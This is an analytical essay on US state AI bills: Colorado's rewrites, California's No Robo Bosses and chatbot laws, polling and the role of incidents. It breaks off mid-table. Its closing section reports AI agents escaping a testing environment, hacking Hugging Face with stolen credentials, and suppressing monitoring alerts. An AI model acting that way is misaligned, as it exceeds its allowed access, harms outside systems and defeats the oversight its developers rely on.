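Colorado's 2024 AI Act had much in common with Connecticut's failed SB 2, including the duty of reasonable care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, writing that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation and deter competition, MultiState reports. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, so its critics had the whole 2025 session to change it.

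Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, introduced a bill in May 2025 to narrow it significantly. Many technology companies thought the changes were too small, and the bill died in the last hours of the session. Polis and other officials also tried late in the session to postpone the act's start until January 2027, but failed. Representative Brianna Titone, the House sponsor, told Pluribus News that venture capitalists remained unhappy after months of negotiations. Legislators moved the start to June 30, 2026, in a special session that summer.

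The extra months did not produce an early agreement. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 189, four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time with the first law.

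SB 189 still covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and government services. What it demands of companies has changed. The 2024 act required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while SB 189 mainly requires them to inform people and let them challenge a result:

- Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limits.
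- Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with a system the law covers.
- After a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language.
- People can correct factual errors in their data and ask a human to reconsider the decision.

On these points, Colorado's narrower law gives a rejected job applicant more than Connecticut's does. Colorado's law also sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law, though it creates no new right to sue.

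*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes SB 189 as repealing significant portions of the 2024 act and delaying it further. Because the 2024 act never took effect, nobody found out whether its duty of care would have reduced discrimination or how much it would have cost, so both sides can repeat their 2024 arguments.

The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. A pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

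### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's HB 2094, which had similar goals to Connecticut's SB 2, got further. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Its sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, said in May 2025 that there was "lots of coordinated effort" to block such bills in the states. Similar bills failed that year in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico. Youngkin's term ended in January 2026, so any later version would go to a different governor.

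In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione hoped HB 1709 would become a model for other Republican states. He made it friendlier to industry, but MultiState reports that a coalition of free-market technology groups still severely criticized it. Another Republican, Representative Brian Harrison, filed a rival bill for an AI "learning laboratory" similar to Utah's sandbox.

Capriglione then filed HB 149, which focused more on government agencies and less on private companies, and it became law in 2025. He had a strong reason to compromise quickly because the Texas legislature would not hold another regular session until 2027. Maroney could try again the following year, and did so twice.

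Party control does not seem to fully explain which bills pass. A Republican governor rejected the Virginia bill, but a Republican legislature passed a weaker one in Texas. Democratic governors resisted or regretted similar proposals in Connecticut and Colorado.

### California's No Robo Bosses bills

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, California's No Robo Bosses Act, dealt only with employment from the start, covering hiring, promotion, discipline and firing. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and from using such systems to infer protected characteristics such as religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

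Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. HR Dive reports that he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to harmless tools. He also said future legislation should address specific problems and avoid a broad regulatory scheme, according to Fisher Phillips.

McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, early in 2026. It covers firing and discipline but leaves out hiring and promotion. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result. The employer must also tell the worker about the system when announcing the decision, and describe the data behind it if the worker asks.

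The bill also forbids employers to use these systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it. Workers cannot sue under SB 947 itself. State officials and local prosecutors enforce it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026). The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10.

Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, the last day he could act on it. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed limits on AI in firing that day, and *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) names the act.

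SB 947 followed Newsom's veto message on SB 7 quite closely and kept that bill's main protection. The message was therefore a better guide to what he would sign than his message on SB 1047 had been. But unions were also pressing him to approve nine AI bills, and said his decisions would affect their support for a presidential campaign. He signed seven, after vetoing several union-backed AI bills the year before. The change across so many bills suggests that McNerney's rewriting only partly explains why Newsom signed SB 947.

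### Where narrowing worked

| Narrower version | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Lost its duty of care | No House vote |
| Colorado rewrite (2025) | Would have narrowed the 2024 act | Died at the end of the session |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Put more emphasis on government agencies | Became law |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Limited its decision rules to employment; added the governor's proposals | Became law |
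| Colorado SB 189 (2026) | Replaced anti-discrimination duties with notice and review | Replaced the 2024 act |
| California SB 947 (2026) | Dropped hiring and promotion | Became law |

These are prominent bills, so four successes out of six is not a reliable success rate for narrowed bills in general.

Narrowing seems to have helped bills pass when it satisfied someone who could stop them. Newsom had said what he disliked about SB 7, and McNerney removed much of it. Lamont's office helped write the final version of SB 5. In the two failures, the sponsors gave up a great deal, but Lamont and the Colorado technology companies still preferred no bill to the one on offer.

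Opponents may also ask for more after each concession. CCIA (2026) opposed even the much narrower SB 5 in March, and still called it overly broad after the final changes. NetChoice, another technology trade group, urged Connecticut to wait for a federal framework. A sponsor who tries to win over every opponent could end up with almost nothing left to pass. Maroney got the governor's agreement, which he needed, without the trade groups' support.

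The concessions a bill's author makes also determine what protection remains. The Connecticut and California laws protect workers but do little about automated lending or housing decisions. Colorado kept the wide range of decisions and weakened the duties instead. Its approach better suits people who mainly want to know when a machine is involved, while California's better suits people who want a firm ban on automated firing.

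### What bundling adds and costs

Combining a disputed proposal with popular ones can give more people a reason to support the whole bill. Besides its employment rules, SB 5 included Lamont's sandbox, training courses, help for small businesses and protections for children. A legislator who doubted the employment rules could still vote for the bill because of its other provisions.

It can also attract new opponents. CT Mirror reports that parents and digital rights groups had criticized the governor's social media proposal, partly because companies would need to collect more data to verify users' ages. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) supported some sections of the bill and opposed others. NetChoice sued Minnesota over mandatory warning labels on social media the same week the Connecticut House approved similar labels.

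In Arkansas, Senator Clint Penzo's SB 258 combined AI rules with comprehensive privacy protections. Committee members found the bill unwieldy, so Penzo removed the AI rules in March 2025. Maroney's bill was also long, at 40 sections, but some of the additions were things the governor wanted, which made its length less of an obstacle.

Combining bills late leaves legislators little time to check what they are passing. Sampson's complaint about the rewrites had merit, even if it also served to delay the bill, because SB 5 affected employers, social media companies, schools and state agencies. If the rules conflict or cover the wrong businesses, the legislature will have to amend them.

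### Delays and study groups

A delayed start makes a bill easier to accept because companies have time to prepare and legislators can promise to fix problems before the law takes effect. It also gives opponents time to change the law before anyone has benefited from it. Colorado's 2024 act was due to take effect about 21 months after Governor Polis signed it, and the legislature postponed that date once before replacing the act.

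Connecticut's employment rules face a smaller version of the same risk. They start 16 months after Lamont signed SB 5, and the legislature holds a full session in between. Colorado's SB 189 is due to start before the 2027 regular session opens, so legislators will have less opportunity to postpone it again. Until 2030, SB 189 also requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action.

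Study groups postpone decisions, but they can also give a future bill a better chance. Connecticut's working group brings legislators together with people from industry, universities and government before anyone files a bill. If the group agrees on rules for general-purpose models, Maroney will start with support that SB 2 never had, but if it doesn't, opponents can cite the disagreement as a reason to wait.

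The law also sets the group a deadline and requires it to propose legislation, so another Connecticut AI bill is likely in 2027 even if no new problem arises. The group may recommend something closer to California's frontier laws or advise legislators to repeal requirements that are not working, so this is different from reintroducing SB 2.

### How governors shaped the second attempt

The governors influenced these bills at different stages. Lamont's veto threats stopped SB 2 before it reached him. Newsom vetoed SB 7 but explained what a better bill might contain. Polis signed a law he had doubts about, then supported efforts to delay it. His approach gave sponsors the earliest victory of the three but also led to two years of renewed negotiation.

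Lamont, Polis and Newsom belong to the same party as the main sponsors of the bills they resisted. They objected more to the effects on the economy and the burden on business than to the aim of preventing discrimination. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and may worry about losing employers even when legislators of the same party consider the rules reasonable.

The kind of objection also affects how easily a bill's author can respond. McNerney could answer a complaint about excessive notices by requiring fewer of them. In 2025, rewording the bill could not answer O'Keefe's main argument against Maroney's proposal, which was that Connecticut was acting too early. By the next session, other states had passed AI laws, and Maroney could offer Lamont something he wanted in return.

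## Does public concern bring AI bills back?

Public concern helps explain why legislators keep filing AI bills, but it explains little about which ones become law. Since 2023 about half of Americans have felt more concerned than excited about AI, and larger majorities want more regulation. Far fewer put AI among the issues that decide their vote, so a governor or committee chair who stops a popular AI bill probably risks little at the next election.

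### Opinion since 2023

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked nearly the same question about whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
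| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The 2021 version described AI as "computer programs", but later versions all share a different wording.

Public concern about AI, as Pew measures it, rose by 14 points in the months after ChatGPT appeared and has barely changed since. Yet the yearly number of state AI bills rose more than sixfold between 2023 and 2025. Steady concern could keep bills coming, especially if legislators needed a session or two to respond, but it cannot easily explain the increase.

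Someone who was uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer to Pew's question both times, so the question can miss growing concern. Answers to narrower questions have changed more. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to the same Pew survey. Among employed adults, the share who were very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

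In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, the share of respondents extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that Democrats accounted for much of the increase. Anger about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, most among young adults (Gallup, 2026).

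Most of this hardening came after the big increases in bills in 2024 and 2025, so it may matter more for the sessions that open in 2027.

### The two parties

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

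On some later survey questions, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to express concern. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew and AP-NORC asked different questions, so the two results do not prove that a gap opened in 15 months. Republicans may also be more reluctant to criticise the pace of AI under a president who promotes the industry, although a majority still did.

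Pew found Democratic and Republican voters equally worried about AI in 2025, yet Democrats sponsored three quarters of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked that year. Democratic legislators therefore did not file more bills because their voters were more worried about AI in general.

### Support for regulation, and how wording changes it

Americans have favoured more AI regulation for as long as pollsters have regularly asked. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026), 58% leaned towards thinking that government would do too little to regulate AI, and 21% towards thinking it would do too much. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and another 27% "somewhat more". Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for AI rules, quotes a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72% wanted more regulation, but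 that question was about the AI industry and came from a comparison of several industries.

In early 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found in a survey of 1,330 adults that 65% thought the government had done too little, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Most people also favor AI rules even if they slow development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% said that government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American technological competition with China. It has an interest in the subject, but no obvious interest in that result. When Rutgers offered a similar choice in August 2026,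 a smaller majority, 59%, wanted AI "strictly regulated" because of its risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation is a stronger position than keeping some rules in place, which may account for much of the difference.

*The AI Safety Majority* shows how much a poll's wording can change its result. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, commissioned the poll of 1,007 likely voters. When the choice was between a ban on more powerful AI systems and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Someone could therefore quote the same poll to show either low or high support for a ban. The word "temporary" probably helped, but the alternative also changed, and anyone who wants standards will prefer a pause to no regulation.

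These numbers give legislators little guidance on any particular bill. Almost nobody has polled the public on the differences between SB 1047 and SB 53, such as whether a company should have to meet a legal standard of care or only follow its own published plan.

### How much voters care

Opinion is the side people take on an issue, and salience is how much weight they give it. On AI, the two differ widely. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, 2026, only 35% named AI among the issues most important to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

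In the same poll, about four in ten registered voters said new laws regulating AI should be a high priority for the next Congress. As many chose investigations of the Trump administration, and eight in ten chose lowering the cost of living (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

AI looks much more pressing when poll questions mention no other issue. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Quinnipiac found in September that 91% considered guardrails on AI important, EconoTimes reports. People can sincerely call a problem urgent and still base their vote on another issue, such as grocery prices.

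Still, if 35% of a legislator's constituents say AI matters to their vote, the legislator has an audience for an AI bill. In October 2026, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked people which party they trusted to do a better job on each of 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither, the highest "neither" share of any issue. Members of both parties therefore have a reason to file a bill and try to become known for it. They have less reason to spend months fighting to pass it, because most voters will judge them on something else.

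### The November 2026 elections

AI did not decide the midterms nationally. In the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Gallup's pre-election list also had the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

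Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, were the part of AI that did reach the campaigns. Opposition to them rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer in Annenberg's surveys (PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*). Levy (2026) wrote in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that by August the dispute had "transformed the midterm election landscape". Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* treats data centres as partly an affordability issue, because candidates could connect them to electricity bills and so to the economy. EconoTimes reports that three in ten registered voters told Gallup that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for Iran.

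It is less clear whether the issue changed many votes. CBS News (2026) exit polls found that Ohio voters who opposed data centres in their community backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so many of these voters would have backed Brown anyway. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, surveyed 3,917 registered voters just before the election and found that 75% of Democratic voters disliked officials who supported local data centres, compared with 44% of Republican voters. After the 2025 state elections, in which critics of data centres did well, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll had yet established whether people voted with the issue in mind.

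A legislator can oppose a data centre over noise and water use without supporting AI safety measures such as audits of AI developers. The two are still loosely linked, because politicians who have seen colleagues gain from criticising AI companies may be more willing to file or cosponsor a bill that those companies dislike.

### How often state policy follows opinion

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, is the best-known test of whether states do what their residents want. National polls rarely include enough people from each state, so Lax and Phillips used a statistical model to estimate every state's opinion on 39 policies from national surveys. The policies covered eight areas, including abortion, education, healthcare and law enforcement. Lax and Phillips then checked whether each state's policy matched what most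 of its residents wanted.

State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Yet a state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents supported it. Both can be true because a policy with 65% support can be more likely to exist than one with 55%, even if many states have neither.

Salience, term limits and the professionalism of a legislature (roughly, how much time, pay and staff its members had) were among the largest influences on how often policy matched public opinion. Interest groups and party control had more effect on whether mismatches were liberal or conservative than on how many there were.

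AI differs from most of these policies because people had argued about abortion and the death penalty for decades and knew what they thought. Still, the findings suggest that large majorities in favor of "more regulation" won't reliably lead to laws while AI is a secondary issue for most voters, but will do so more reliably if it becomes a major one.

Legislators may also not know what their constituents think. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen group of state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Few legislators have comparable figures on AI for their districts.

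### What officials think

Surveys of state legislators on AI are scarce. The nearest substitute is *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*, in which Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Most supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support grew to a majority by 2023. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials don't vote on state bills, but many legislators start in local office, and the rise in Republican support coincided with the jump in Pew's figures.

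Senior congressional staff have doubted that AI matters much to voters. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% listed AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to Americans in the midterms, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93% listed inflation and the cost of living. Staff who think voters care little about AI will advise their members to file an AI bill if they like, but to use their political influence on other issues.

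### Why majorities get bills more often than laws

Majorities supported regulation throughout 2024 and 2025, yet most AI bills failed. But the enactment rate is a poor test of whether public opinion matters. If eight legislators in a state file competing chatbot bills and one passes, seven bills have failed even though the public got the law it wanted. Lax and Phillips avoided this problem by checking whether a state had the policy, regardless of how many bills it took. AI bills also pass about as often as bills on other subjects, including many that few people have an opinion about.

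California's history supports the view that public concern explains why legislators file AI bills, while governors and organised interests decide which of them pass. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Pew had just found that 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. When he asked state agencies for a "kill switch" two years later, the latest figure was 52%. General concern had barely changed, so it cannot explain his change of mind. The AI agents' attacks on outside systems are a likelier cause.

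Observers tend to cite public opinion and incidents together. After legislators filed California's December bills, Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Newsweek that public trust in AI had fallen "perhaps to an all-time low", and mentioned the Hugging Face attack in the next sentence. Low public trust and the attack may both have encouraged the legislators, but the order of events cannot show how much either contributed.

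The reply goes too far if it denies that public concern can help a bill pass. In a package like Connecticut's SB 5, public attention may help by making it politically risky to vote against the popular provisions, such as protections for children. But companies have the most influence over details that voters do not follow, such as audit dates and revenue thresholds. A governor can therefore sign an AI safety law, take credit for it with a worried public and still give its opponents much of what they asked for.

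### Data that could separate filing from passage

To test whether public concern brings AI bills back, researchers would first need yearly estimates of opinion in each state, based on identical questions. Pew's 2026 sample averages about 70 people per state, which is far too few to use directly, so they would have to combine several surveys and model the results, as Lax and Phillips did. They would need to measure salience separately, by asking people to weigh AI against other issues. They could then match both measures to a record of every AI bill, including earlier attempts to pass it, the groups that lobbied on it and the governor's stated position.

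If public concern leads legislators only to file bills, a rise in a state's concern should be followed by more new and refiled bills the next year, but not by more laws after accounting for lobbying and the governor. If the priority voters give AI also helps bills pass, bills facing similar opposition should pass more often in states where more voters rank AI among their top issues, and more often within a state as more of its voters do.

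An experiment like Butler and Nickerson's would give firmer evidence. Before a session, researchers could poll each district on a specific AI bill that failed the year before and send the results to half the legislators, chosen at random. If those legislators sponsored more AI bills but voted no differently from the rest, public concern would be bringing bills back without helping them pass.

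## Do accidents and harms involving AI bring bills back?

Harms involving AI help bring bills back, but they affect a bill's timing and support more than its contents. California's 2026 law on children and chatbots is named after a teenager who died in 2025, but several of its main provisions had already appeared in other bills. After AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California legislators returned to ideas the state had considered two years earlier.

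### What an incident gives a bill's author

Legislatures don't have time to consider every bill. When an AI bill's subject is in the news, a committee chair who might have let the bill expire has a reason to hear it, and other members have a reason to cosponsor it.

An incident can also supply witnesses. A parent who has lost a child can describe a harm that an expert can only predict, and legislators find it awkward to turn such a witness away. If the family sues, the bill's author can cite specific allegations against a particular company rather than only a general risk. But a lawsuit can also weaken the case for a bill, because opponents can argue that existing law already provides a remedy.

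A new argument may be the most useful thing for a bill that has already failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California chatbot bill, on October 13, 2025. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, linked the two events in a statement from her office, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). A plan for adults was weak evidence for a bill about children, but it let her reopen the argument within two days of the veto.

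### Two deaths and two bills

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In California, Senator Steve Padilla filed SB 243 on January 30, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill introducing obligations for the provision of chatbots used by minors*, the first version addressed suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and suicides among minors, and would have required regular outside audits. Earlier state chatbot laws had only required disclosure that users were dealing with a machine. This change in focus after Setzer's death is some of the best evidence that an incident can influence what a bill contains.

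Garcia became the bill's most prominent supporter. She appeared with Senator Steve Padilla at a July 8 press conference, which StateScoop covered, and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. On August 27, Senator Steve Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. He cited the two deaths together and argued that the industry could not police itself (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025).

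SB 243 became weaker over the next two weeks, which suggests that public alarm does not shape the details of bills. The July 3 text, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), would have made companies take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally. It would also have made every chatbot tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that it was artificial. The September 4 version dropped the rule on engagement. According to the Legislature's analysis of that version, it required the general disclosure only where a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, with further duties towards users known to be minors.

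Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, endorsed SB 243 within days of its filing (Common Sense Media, 2025). It and several other groups withdrew their support just before the final votes because of changes to the bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). One group objected to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on September 10, and the Senate passed it 33 to 3 the next day.

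Those groups preferred AB 1064, which the legislature also passed that month. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday.

Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. Technology trade groups had made a similar argument in advertisements and letters. Two of them, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, had come to accept SB 243 as the milder alternative.

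Public attention to the deaths was therefore not enough to get the stricter bill past the governor, though it may have made it harder for him to veto both bills. Newsom also had a precedent for signing SB 243, which resembled a law that New York had adopted earlier in 2025.

### From the veto to Adam's Law

AB 1064's supporters began planning to bring it back as soon as it was vetoed. Common Sense said it would revise the bill over the autumn and try to pass it quickly in 2026, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). A week after the veto, the group also filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's language, as MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes. Californians can enact a law by popular vote, so the measure could pass without the governor's signature.

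OpenAI responded in December with a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243. Each measure stated that whichever received more votes would prevail. In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals, calling for age estimation, independent audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. CalMatters reports that the merger dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk.

Other child safety advocates objected that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had been lobbying alongside it (LAist). Padilla welcomed the compromise but wanted the legislature to handle the subject, because the merged measure would have amended the state constitution and so been hard to revise. Common Sense and OpenAI later paused the campaign, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

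Newsom had promised in his veto message to help develop a new children's bill in 2026. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan filed AB 2023 on February 17, with Padilla as principal coauthor (GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026)). Padilla carried a parallel bill, SB 1119, in the Senate. Bauer-Kahan and Padilla, who had carried separate bills in 2025, were now working together, so Newsom would no longer have a milder rival bill to sign instead.

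SB 1119, which its authors named Adam's Law, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 at the end of August. Newsom signed it on September 10. A picture in the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Raine's mother, Maria, holding a photograph of her son at an event for the new laws that day.

Much of the law had been proposed before. The information below about its origins comes mainly from Digital Policy Alert, CalMatters and the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

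| Provision of Adam's Law | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Independent audits | SB 243 as Padilla filed it in January 2025; the merged ballot measure |
| Liability for harmful output, such as encouraging self-harm | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 |
| Age checks | AB 1043, a 2025 law by Wicks |
| Limits on advertising to children | The merged ballot measure |

The provision that responds most directly to Raine's death requires the company to notify a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when it knows that a child has self-harmed. Another addition sets default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, which parents can change, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Tobey and colleagues found no other state with such limits.

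The new law also avoided the problem that Newsom had named. AB 1064 would have kept children from using a chatbot that could foreseeably cause harm. SB 1119 lets them use it, but makes the company liable if it fails to take reasonable measures to prevent specified kinds of harm. The policy chief of OpenAI, the defendant in the Raine lawsuit, urged Newsom to sign the bill (O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). The Children's Advocacy Institute, which wanted stricter rules, opposed an earlier version, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026).

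A chatbot bill would probably have returned to California's legislature in 2026 even if nobody had heard of Adam Raine, since AB 1064 had willing authors, an organised sponsor and a governor who had promised to try again. His parents' campaign is more likely to have affected the size of the majority and how politically damaging another veto would have been. Rewriting the bill also mattered, because AB 1064 had reached Newsom only weeks after the lawsuit, when the story was newest, and he still vetoed it.

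### Chatbot bills in other states

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) at first listed nearly 100 chatbot bills for the year and later listed about 126 in 37 states.

A death in one state can prompt a bill in another. Garcia lives in Florida but took her case to legislatures around the country, and California acted on it. Families elsewhere had similar stories. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

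The deaths only partly explain why there were so many bills. By January 2026 legislators could copy laws from New York and California, and McQue reports that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their own products. A company that expects a law has a reason to propose a mild one early. Some of the 126 bills may therefore have resulted more from the industry's response to the deaths than from the deaths themselves.

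### AI agents and the attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Other AI companies disclosed that their agents had also entered outside systems.

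In the autumn, soon after the incidents, Senator Brian Schatz and two other Democrats tried to force a vote on a bill that would have created an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and required developers to share new models with the government before releasing them. Schatz argued that agents were already escaping and causing harm, and that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happened (Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The attacks strengthened the senators' argument, but as members of the minority party they had no control over the Senate's timetable.

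In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit asks a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them. Its main claim is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, a long-established legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta also alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

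OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had found the same problem and that the suit singled it out. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Bonta used some of the company's disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that disclosing problems is risky. If they voluntarily disclose less, legislators will have a better case for requiring incident reports.

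Three weeks after filing the suit under existing law, Bonta appeared with Senator Josh Becker to present new AI bills for the whole industry. Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor AB 1 and SB 27, the two most prominent frontier model bills of December 2026, Newsweek reports.

Bonta said at the press conference that existing laws apply to AI and that California needs to build on them as enforcement reveals new risks (White). These positions are compatible, but opponents can exploit them. Companies can argue that nuisance law is enough if he wins, and legislators can argue that the law has a gap if he loses. A court may take years to decide, so in 2027 both sides will probably base their arguments on the complaint alone.

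Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also spoke at the press conference. He said that competition keeps companies from using safety practices that already exist. An insider can explain why an accident happened and why it might happen again, but opponents can contradict an insider more easily than they can contradict the grieving parents at the chatbot hearings.

### Which came first, the bill or the incident?

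Comparing dates rules out some of the causes that supporters and journalists later suggest for a bill, because a bill cannot be a response to something that had not yet happened.

| Event | Already filed or passed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
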